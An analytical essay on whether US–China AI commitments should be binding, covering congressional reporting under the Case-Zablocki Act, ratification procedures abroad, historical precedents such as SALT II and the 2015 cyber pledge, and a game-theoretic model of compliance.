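Until 2023 a president could make a political commitment without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every executive agreement, but the State Department read it as covering only binding ones. Congress amended the Act in December 2022, effective September 2023. Each month the Secretary must now also send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees any "qualifying non-binding instruments" that officials finalised in the previous month, with a description of the legal authority for each. The State Department must publish most of these texts at least every 120 days.

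A non-binding instrument with a foreign government qualifies in either of two ways. It qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or the senior opposition member of either committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. The State Department's implementing regulation, eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), lists seven factors for judging significance:

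- the instrument's importance to relations with another country, for example because it starts a significant new policy;
- effects on the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States;
- effects on the laws of individual US states;
- effects on the federal budget;
- any need to change American law;
- a new commitment or risk for the whole nation;
- congressional or public interest.

The AI commitments of September 2026 are strong candidates under these seven factors. An incident channel with China is a significant new initiative, and the public interest is obvious. Neither the channel nor the dialogue seems to require a change in American law, but an instrument can qualify without meeting all seven factors because officials have to weigh them together.

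The same regulation contains an exception that closely fits the September commitments. When a document records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials and becomes public within 30 days, the State Department will not submit it to Congress "in most instances". The White House published its fact sheet on the last day of Xi's visit, so the department could reasonably conclude that Congress already had all the available information.

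But there may be more than the fact sheet, because the two published versions probably came from a common draft. On 25 September 2015, the Obama White House likewise announced an understanding with Xi on cyber theft in a fact sheet, and China announced it in its own readout. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, think an undisclosed formal agreement lay behind those announcements. If a fuller text on AI incidents exists, or negotiators write one, the exception for published outcomes would not cover it, and the significance test would very likely require the Secretary to send it to Congress.

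Congress could see a text some time before the public does, because the duty to report an instrument to Congress begins when officials finalise it, while the duty to publish it begins only when it becomes operative. The State Department might therefore not have to publish anything about the incident channel until the channel opens.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be much easier to keep from Congress. It appears to be oral, and the Act explicitly requires officials to write down oral agreements only when they are binding. The Congressional Research Service notes that some Supreme Court case law would support reading the omission of non-binding oral agreements as deliberate. The Act also excludes any non-binding instrument that takes effect or is carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon would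 have to carry out a promise to keep people in military decisions.

Despite that exclusion, the State Department has reported a multilateral *Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* as a qualifying instrument, based on the president's power to conduct diplomacy. It could report a written version of the Shenzhen promise in the same way, though Congress might struggle to make it do so.

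Committee members have used the letter procedure successfully. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the Secretary of State included the diplomatic notes in his next monthly report. A member could write a similar letter about the AI dialogue, but it would be of little use for the Shenzhen promise if no text exists. Bradley and colleagues also think that a letter would not work for instruments covered by the defence exclusion, because they fall outside the definition.

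The system relies heavily on agencies to identify their own significant instruments. The Treasury leads the AI talks, so its officials may have to decide whether a text is significant and, if so, send it to the State Department within 15 days. Compliance has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security law site, has sued over late and missing publications. On 31 August a federal judge in Washington let most of the case go ahead, holding that the publisher could sue because the Act entitles the public to the information.

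### The study of American practice

When Bradley and colleagues began their study, nobody knew how many non-binding agreements the United States had made, because no government office kept a complete collection. They built two databases. One contains more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other contains more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, which look like treaties, often with numbered articles and termination clauses, but which the parties do not intend to be legally binding. To find these agreements, the team searched agency websites, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments. They also interviewed American officials and surveyed lawyers and officials in other countries.

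The formal agreements came from 34 agencies. More than half involved regulatory cooperation, and a similar share involved exchanging information. About a fifth mentioned inspections, but these subject counts come from searches for set phrases, so they show little about how intrusive the inspections were. Nearly two-thirds of the agreements had a clause on termination or withdrawal. The State Department tells agencies to avoid "shall" in non-binding texts because it suggests a legal duty, but 45 per cent of the agreements used it.

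Bradley and colleagues conclude that non-binding agreements are displacing binding ones. Their figures allow a comparison only up to 2016, by which point non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber executive agreements. There is good evidence that non-binding agreements have become more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain because agencies find recent digital records more easily than old paper ones, which would make older agreements seem rarer than they were. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on interviews, in which nearly every American official and all but one of the foreign respondents reported growing use.

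There were far more agreements than the researchers could obtain. The Defense Department identified about 6,000 documents that might fall within their request, more than they found in the rest of the government combined, but had released only several hundred when the article went to press. The amended Case-Zablocki Act excludes the department's non-binding agreements.

The study also gives a rough idea of how the State Department might apply its significance test. The department's annual digest of American practice in international law is supposed to cover significant developments, but it mentioned only 112 formal non-binding agreements between 1989 and 2019, about five per cent of those in the database for the same years. Officials may interpret the 2022 amendment more broadly, but they have wide discretion not to.

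### Approval in other capitals

China's constitution gives the State Council, its cabinet, the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president carries out its decision. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee must approve political treaties, treaties on borders or extradition, any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law, and any that the parties have agreed to ratify. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval, and some agreements made by ministries need only be filed. Regulations in force since January 2023 set out in more detail how ministries must clear their drafts.

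A binding incident channel could therefore probably go ahead with State Council approval alone, while a treaty limiting military AI would almost certainly need a Standing Committee vote. Unlike the US Senate, the Standing Committee is not an independent obstacle, because the Communist Party leadership controls its agenda. A treaty can still sit there unratified, as the nuclear test-ban treaty has since the government submitted it more than two decades ago. The 1990 law covers only documents that have the nature of a treaty, so Xi's promises to Biden and Trump did not need approval from either body.

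Russia ratifies important treaties by federal law, which requires votes in both chambers of parliament and the president's signature. Under its 1995 law on treaties, these treaties include agreements on disarmament and arms control. Parliament can vote very quickly when the Kremlin is in favour. In January 2021, for example, both chambers approved the five-year extension of New START on the same day.

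In the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations and decides whether to sign and conclude an agreement. The European Parliament must consent to several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where it legislates on equal terms with the Council. Non-binding texts skip most of this procedure, but the European Commission may still need the Council's approval to sign one. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it.

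The British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, but Parliament does not have to vote in favour. These rules apply only to binding agreements. In 2021 a House of Lords committee asked the government to report significant non-binding ones too. The issue became controversial the following year, when ministers used a memorandum of understanding to arrange the transfer of asylum seekers to Rwanda.

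### SALT II: observed without ratification

An agreement can survive a failed ratification. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in Vienna in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. The treaty already faced strong opposition in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one.

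Each government nevertheless said that it would keep to the SALT II limits if the other did. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed", continued this policy as president. In 1985, when a new American submarine would have taken the United States over one of the limits, he ordered the navy to dismantle an older one. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it.

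Observance was selective. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when Brezhnev signed, and never made the cut to 2,250. It could argue that the cut depended on a treaty that had never entered into force. Reagan's administration also accused it of testing a forbidden new missile and of encrypting test data that the United States needed to check compliance. Moscow denied breaking the limits. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on SALT II, and that November the US air force exceeded one of the treaty's limits by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

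For about six years, a promise of mutual restraint under SALT II served much of the purpose of a ratified treaty. SALT II is only partly comparable to current AI promises because it set numerical limits and contained detailed definitions. Negotiators had spent almost seven years working these out because they expected the text to become law. Governments could observe it informally because the drafting was already done.

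### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. By late 2025 the EU and more than a dozen states had signed, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, but none had ratified.

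The convention's parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights a system has harmed. The convention excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. An incident inside an AI laboratory or a military command might therefore fall outside the convention even if both governments had ratified it.

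The Council of Europe's AI convention is poorly suited to a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The United States took part in the negotiations as an observer state, but ratification under Trump looks very unlikely, given his hostility to international regulation of AI. China did not take part and has not signed. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but only if all existing parties agree.

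### Enacting the promise without a treaty

Two governments can also agree on a rule politically and then each write it into its own law. International bank capital rules work this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has no power to make law. In 1988 it published the first Basel accord, which called on international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. No legislature ratified the accord. American regulators instead issued capital rules under powers Congress had already given them, and the European Community passed directives that its member states had to carry out.

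A bank that breaks such a rule answers to its national regulator, so no international court is needed. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has also compared members' rules with the agreed standards and published grades. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", which was embarrassing but had no legal consequences. China joined the committee in 2009 and adopted its standards, so the US and Chinese governments both have long experience with this method.

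The weakness of the Basel method is that every government controls its own timetable. American regulators proposed rules for the final part of the third Basel accord in July 2023. Banks lobbied hard against them, and the regulators had not adopted final rules by the end of 2025. The method also suits promises that regulators can express as a ratio, and human control of a weapon has no equivalent figure.

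A legislature can pass a statute that writes a non-binding international commitment into national law. Bradley and colleagues give the example of the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. Congress put it into effect through the Clean Diamond Trade Act, so an importer can break American law by ignoring the scheme, even though it does not legally bind the United States.

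A partial example already exists for AI. In the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it named include the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law came five weeks after Biden and Xi affirmed human control in Lima. It has much the same content as that promise but was not written to implement it, since the bill had been moving through Congress for months.

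The provision is still fairly weak because it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", with no penalty and no ban on spending. It would embarrass an administration that wanted to automate nuclear launches and give Congress grounds to object, but it might not stop one. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues would have gone further by denying money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

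China appears to have no published law equivalent to the 2024 American provision. Its promise rests on Xi's statement in Lima and on government policy papers. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the nuclear forces. The Standing Committee added a general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, that calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article concerns civilian technology, which suggests that Beijing would find it easier to legislate on AI incidents at companies than on its military command.

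Matching laws would give each government a definite text to cite. A Chinese statute requiring human approval for the use of nuclear weapons would be harder to disown than a sentence in a readout, and Beijing could publish it without revealing how its command system works. The other government would still have to judge whether China's armed forces obeyed it. Either legislature could also repeal its law without breaching an obligation to the other country.

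### Bypassing the legislature

John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment because "you can't pass a treaty anymore." His answer illustrates the democratic objection that a president who expects to lose a vote can choose a form of agreement that does not need one. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made nearly identical arrangements for exchanging safety information with Vietnam and Australia, one binding and the other not. Bradley and colleagues argue that if the two forms can substitute for each other so easily, weaker rules for one will encourage officials to use it. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation for the Council of Europe, describes the problem as "circumvention" of treaty procedures.

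After a dispute over a non-binding UN compact on migration, a Swiss parliamentary committee warned of a "creeping weakening" of parliament's democratic rights. The Swiss government promised more consultation but said that parliament could not help write every such text, because there were too many and the deadlines were short.

The case for speed is fairly strong for AI. A treaty that took as long to negotiate as SALT II could easily end up regulating systems no longer in use. An incident channel also mostly commits officials to talk to one another, which presidents have always been able to order. Requiring a two-thirds Senate vote would let 34 senators block even that. The case for a vote is much stronger when a promise restricts weapons or requires American companies to give information to the Chinese government.

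Secrecy is a weaker argument. Governments have good reasons to hide some details of an incident channel, such as the technical signs that would prompt a warning, but Congress can receive those details without publishing them. The reporting rules already allow a classified annex, according to an explanation of the 2022 amendment in the Congressional Record (2022), and classified texts are exempt from publication. Stricter reporting might still push officials towards telephone calls and unwritten understandings. Bradley and colleagues doubt this would happen often, since agencies and their successors need a written text to work from. Leaders at a summit have less need of one. Even a written Shenzhen agreement might have escaped reporting, because the exclusion for defence instruments is so broad. Narrowing that exclusion so that the committees at least received military AI commitments in confidence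 would address much of the democratic objection without slowing any negotiation.

A vote might also make a promise last longer, because it would show the other government that support extended beyond one president. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the Iran deal in 2015, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Approval doesn't guarantee that a promise will last, however. The Senate consented to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019.

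## Why rivals choose non-binding promises, and when they keep them

A president who might lose a Senate vote has reason to prefer a political commitment to a treaty, but governments also make political commitments when approval at home would be easy. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) argues that they do so mainly because they can reach informal agreements quickly and secretly, and can later change or drop them with less embarrassment than a treaty, which openly stakes a country's reputation on keeping it.

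Informal agreements can deal with the most serious matters, as in Lipson's example of the Cuban missile crisis. On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept that part of the bargain secret. The next day, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A treaty would have taken months and required President Kennedy to defend the concession to the Senate and his NATO allies. The United States had removed its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963.

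Abbott and Snidal put more weight on the difficulty of bargaining. When a text will be legally binding, each side's lawyers try to foresee every way it could hurt them, which takes longest when nobody understands the problem well. A softer agreement lets governments start with a rough version, see how it works and revise it. This is a good argument for starting with a softer agreement on AI incidents, since Washington and Beijing have little shared experience of which events deserve a warning.

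Informality can also hide a disagreement. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a vague statement of basic principles for relations between their countries. It wrongly seemed to show that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. Lipson notes that the political scientist Alexander George called parts of the statement a "pseudoagreement". The Shenzhen understanding could hide a similar disagreement if American officials think China accepted a limit on its weapons while Chinese officials think Xi endorsed a general principle.

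### The case for a binding promise

The usual argument for treaties is that they are more credible. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, compares a country's reputation to collateral on a loan. A government that breaks its word will get less in return for its next promise, and it loses more by breaking a treaty than a political commitment. But breaking a political commitment still has consequences. Lipson cites a 1984 message to Congress in which Ronald Reagan accused Moscow of violating both "legal obligations and political commitments" on arms control.

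Governments often choose non-binding promises, which is puzzling if binding ones are worth more. Guzman doubts that flexibility is the reason. Each government wants to be free to leave but wants the other to be bound, and a non-binding text frees both. Governments that want an easy exit can also write one into a treaty, even allowing termination without notice. But Guzman accepts that domestic politics explains part of the choice, and this makes the flexibility argument more plausible, because two presidents can amend a political commitment at their next meeting, whereas an amended treaty may have to go back to the Senate.

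Guzman's own explanation is that breaching an international agreement usually destroys value. A company that breaks a contract pays damages, so the victim gains what the company loses, but a state that breaks a treaty harms its own reputation, which benefits the victim little. Two governments that think a breach is fairly likely may therefore prefer an agreement that would hurt their reputations less if broken.

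Guzman illustrates this with a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal. Suppose that two countries each gain 5 if both keep an agreement and nothing if both break it. Without the clause they keep it half the time, so each can expect 2.5. With the clause, a country that breaks the agreement also loses 2 in reputation. If the clause raises the chance of compliance to 60 per cent, each expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and both do better without it. If it raises the chance to 70 per cent, each expects 2.9, and both do better with it. The clause benefits them only if it raises the chance of compliance above about 64 per cent. Guzman applies the same reasoning to monitoring and to the choice between a treaty and a non-binding text.

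Guzman's theory seems to fit partners better than rivals. In one of his examples, a nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia, he assumes that Washington gains little when Moscow's reputation suffers. But Washington might welcome that harm. Moscow's loss would then partly benefit Washington, as contract damages benefit the injured party, and rivals should be more willing than friends to accept a binding agreement that punishes breach. Yet the great powers' AI promises are non-binding, so domestic politics, or each government's fear of being the one that breaks its word, probably matters more here than the joint loss from a breach.

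### When a promise enforces itself

No court is likely to enforce an AI promise between Washington and Beijing, so each government has to find it worth keeping. Game theorists model this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round each player does best by cheating, but over many rounds both do better if neither cheats.

Suppose that two governments promise not to train AI models above a certain size. Five quantities determine whether they keep the promise:

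- **c** is what each government gets in a year when both keep the promise.
- **d** is what a government gets in a year when it cheats and the other, not yet having noticed, keeps the promise.
- **p** is what each gets in every year after restraint has collapsed.
- **δ**, the discount factor, is how much a government values next year's payoff relative to this year's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **q** is the probability that the other side detects the cheating by the end of the year.

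We assume that a state does better by cheating (d) than under mutual restraint (c), and better under mutual restraint than after it collapses (p). We also assume that restraint ends permanently once cheating is detected.

A government that cheats for one year gains d − c. If the other side catches it, it then loses c − p in every later year. Those losses are worth δ(c − p) + δ²(c − p) + … today, which adds up to δ(c − p)/(1 − δ). Since the government loses this amount only with probability q, restraint pays when

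d − c ≤ qδ(c − p)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

**q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / [δ(c − p)].**

If a government wouldn't gain by cheating for one year, it wouldn't gain by cheating for several, because after each year undetected it faces the same choice again. The table gives the lowest detection probability that sustains restraint in five cases. The payoffs are arbitrary, so only the comparisons between rows matter.

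| Case | c | d | p | δ | Lowest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest temptation, patient governments | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Large temptation | 3 | 13 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Modest temptation, impatient governments | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Large temptation, but both fear a race | 3 | 13 | −7 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Overwhelming temptation | 3 | 25 | 1 | 0.9 | None is high enough |

In the first case, a one-in-nine chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. For a less patient government, with δ at 0.5, only certain detection is enough. A government might discount the future this heavily because an election is near, or because it doubts that the other side will keep the arrangement going. Faster checks would reduce the chance of detection needed. If the gains from cheating came evenly through the year and the other side could respond each quarter, a detection probability of about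 0.19 per quarter would be enough.

The formula leaves out the harm that cheating does to the other side. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make the same point about trade. Retaliation has to hurt the cheat at least as much as cheating helped it, however much the victim lost. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

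Ratification can affect the calculation in two ways. A treaty often provides for inspections, which raise q, though a political commitment such as the Iran nuclear deal can provide for them too. A treaty also puts more reputation at risk. In the second row of the table, a reputational loss of 2 would lower the threshold from 0.56 to 0.51 if it occurred only in the year after detection, and to 0.28 if it recurred every year. The credibility of treaties therefore depends heavily on how long other governments remember a breach.

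### If an AI lead is decisive

Some officials and researchers believe the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI system would gain a lasting advantage. The more firmly a government believes this, the larger d becomes. With the payoffs in the first row, the threshold reaches 1 when d is 21. Above that, the government would cheat even if it were certain the other side would find out within the year.

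Belief in a decisive lead also undermines the punishment. The model assumes that a cheat suffers as much as its victim when restraint collapses. But a government that believed its secret system would give it military superiority would expect to do better after the collapse than before, so its p would be higher than its c and no value of q would make restraint worthwhile. Detection could then help only if it came early enough for the other side to stop the project or catch up.

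If a government instead expects unrestrained competition to end in a catastrophic accident or loss of control, p falls. The fourth row of the table shows that enough fear can completely offset a large temptation. A leader can also expect that a race would bring either victory or disaster. Persuading such a leader that the danger is real may do as much for restraint as better monitoring.

For the same reason, promises about AI incidents are much easier to keep than limits on training. A government might want to hide an embarrassing accident, but it gains little by staying silent about one that could spread to its own networks or that the other side might mistake for an attack.

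### What the model leaves out

In the model, both governments have fixed payoffs that they know. In reality, nobody knows what a large lead in AI would be worth, and its value could change within months. A government might promise something sincerely and then discover that a new training method has made cheating far more attractive.

Trump has two years left in office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, while observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term at a leadership congress in 2027. The formula would have to hold for each leader separately, and it is harder to satisfy for one who won't be in office to suffer the consequences.

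Groups within a country can also have different interests. An AI company or a defence ministry may gain from breaking a promise while exporters bear the losses from retaliation. The company might even break it without telling its own government. The other side may also mistake an accident or other innocent conduct for cheating. If such false alarms occur in one year out of ten and each one ends restraint for good, the detection probability needed in the first row rises from 0.11 to about 0.31, and even two honest governments would keep their agreement for only about ten years on average. Governments therefore have reason to consult before retaliating, although a cheat can use the consultations to gain time.

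Detection also has to lead to a response, so the q in the formula is the chance that the other side both notices cheating and responds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Japan broke it repeatedly. Downs and colleagues cite research by Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of these violations and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it did know about.

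### Whether states keep their agreements

In the early 1990s a group of scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states comply with most treaties most of the time and that punishment plays little part in this. They attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, weak administration or unexpected economic and social change. They recommended clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping countries that are struggling to comply.

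Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. In their analogy, a school orchestra still makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut by three-quarters. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those that would be hard to keep without enforcement. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that the treaties required little of the states that signed them.

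They call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II was shallow. It required cuts in launchers and bombers, but by their account it allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. This may help explain why both governments could observe so much of it even though it was never ratified. As trade agreements became deeper, governments strengthened enforcement. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling, but the World Trade Organization removed that veto when it took over.

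The end of the Cold War is harder for this theory to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty required the superpowers to destroy weapons they had been building for decades, but set no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but add that comparing these treaties with earlier Soviet behaviour may exaggerate their depth, because the political system behind that behaviour was disappearing. This point is fair for START but weaker for the missile treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

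Nearly all the US–China AI commitments are shallow. Both governments already had good reasons to talk about AI risks and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. If they keep these promises for several years, that will be weak evidence that they would also keep a promise to limit the training of AI models.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the largest statistical review of treaties, reached more pessimistic conclusions than the Chayeses did. It identified 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 that were good enough to include in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

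The review also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective. It found that where treaties did work, they worked through socialisation and shared norms more than through slower legal processes. Political commitments can also create norms and habits of contact, so the second finding weakens the case for insisting on a treaty.

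This evidence has little direct bearing on AI, however. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties with the absence of treaties, not with political commitments on the same subject. Their method also suits treaties with many members, because statisticians can compare countries that joined with countries that did not. They cannot make that comparison for an agreement between two nuclear powers.

### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

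The closest precedent for the September 2026 commitments is the understanding that Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not hack trade secrets, or knowingly support such hacking, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Obama had signed an order that April allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials told reporters that they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

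Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in China's interests. The monthly count of networks these groups had broken into dropped from between 60 and 70 in 2014 to fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015, according to Lawfare. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) adds that 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge, whereas FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. The numbers of groups may not be strictly comparable, but the monthly counts of networks also fell. American security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in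 U.S* (2016).

It is hard to credit the pledge with most of the decline, because FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the pledge. FireEye pointed to several other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking in 2013 and the American threat of sanctions. The US Justice Department had also indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage in May 2014. John Carlin, who oversaw such cases at the department, stressed that indictment when he explained the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

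This sequence fits the repeated game reasonably well. By 2015 the United States had shown that it could identify individual hackers and was willing to punish them, which made getting caught both more likely and more damaging. The sequence also supports the argument of Downs and colleagues, because Xi promised something his government had apparently already begun to do. The pledge may still have helped by giving American officials an agreed standard to hold China to.

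FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed, so better-hidden operations would have looked like restraint. It was also hard to tell whether the intrusions it found broke the pledge, which prohibited theft only for commercial advantage. FireEye reported, for example, that Chinese groups had continued to break into semiconductor companies. But an investigator who finds stolen chip designs on a Chinese server may be unable to tell whether they were meant for a company or for the armed forces.

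The dispute over compliance became public in 2018. In March, the US Trade Representative cited Chinese hacking among the grounds for new tariffs. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said the campaign violated China's commitment. Beijing denied that it supported commercial theft.

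By then the two countries were in a trade war. American officials had a reason to accuse China of cheating, and China had less to gain from restraint, since the United States was already imposing the kind of penalty that restraint was supposed to avoid. No independent body could settle whether China had cheated. The pledge probably contributed to two or three years of reduced commercial hacking, a modest but worthwhile result for a few sentences in a fact sheet.

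### Do ratified agreements last longer?

Ratified treaties have generally lasted longer than the political commitments discussed so far, but four major arms-control treaties have failed or lost American participation since 2002.

| Agreement | Did the US ratify it? | Years in effect for the US | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Yes | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew |
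| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Yes | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | 2002–2020 | The US withdrew, and Russia followed in 2021 |
| New START | Yes | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty later expired |
| SALT II limits | No | About 1980–1986 | Reagan stopped observing them |
| Pledge on cyber theft | No | From 2015 | American officials declared it broken in 2018 |
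| US–China AI talks under Biden | No | 2024 | The governments never announced a second session |

The table is weaker evidence than it seems, because states tend to ratify agreements they already expect to keep, and these four treaties also had detailed rules and, in most cases, inspections or monitoring flights. The non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 has outlasted all four.

In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. A group of House members sued him for acting without Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case. In practice, a president can leave a treaty without anyone's permission, even though joining one requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

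America's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seems to have done limited damage to its reputation. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, Russia signed another nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Russia did retaliate the day after the ABM Treaty ended by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. Withdrawing with notice is lawful, so it may damage trust in a government less than secret cheating would.

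The INF Treaty shows how long a state can take to respond to a violation it has detected. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and Russia denied it. The United States withdrew only in August 2019, after giving notice that February. By then American officials were also complaining that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles in large numbers.

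Congress tried to slow the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A defence law for 2020 required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A year later, the Biden administration decided not to rejoin. Rejoining might have needed a new Senate vote, so the difficulty of ratification can also make a broken commitment harder to restore.

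Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, although the treaty had no clause allowing this and Washington called the step legally invalid. Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data, but said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. American officials could no longer fully confirm that it did, but they reported no large excess. For three years, Russia therefore treated the limits much like a political commitment while openly disregarding its legal duty to allow inspections.

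The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it had to end in February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump instead called for a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that would include China, as Daily Sabah reports. China has less reason to accept limits, because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

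The US–China AI talks of 2024 ended far more quietly. Neither government had to give notice, state a reason or wait six months, and the public record doesn't show which of them lost interest first. A treaty requiring an annual meeting would have made the first missed meeting a breach. That is an advantage of a binding agreement, but a published meeting schedule would provide much of it, because journalists and legislators would know when to ask what had happened.

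### Trade, chips and the AI talks

Governments can also enforce a promise through linkage, which means making cooperation in one field depend on behaviour in another. Downs and colleagues mention Henry Kissinger's linking of issues in dealing with the Soviet Union. In the repeated game, linkage gives each country more to lose by cheating. If each country also lost 2 a year in trade when an AI promise collapsed, the detection threshold in the first row of the earlier table would fall from 0.11 to about 0.06.

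But a trade dispute could then also destroy an AI agreement that both sides were keeping. A one-in-ten chance of this each year would raise the threshold back to about 0.12, cancelling the benefit of linkage.

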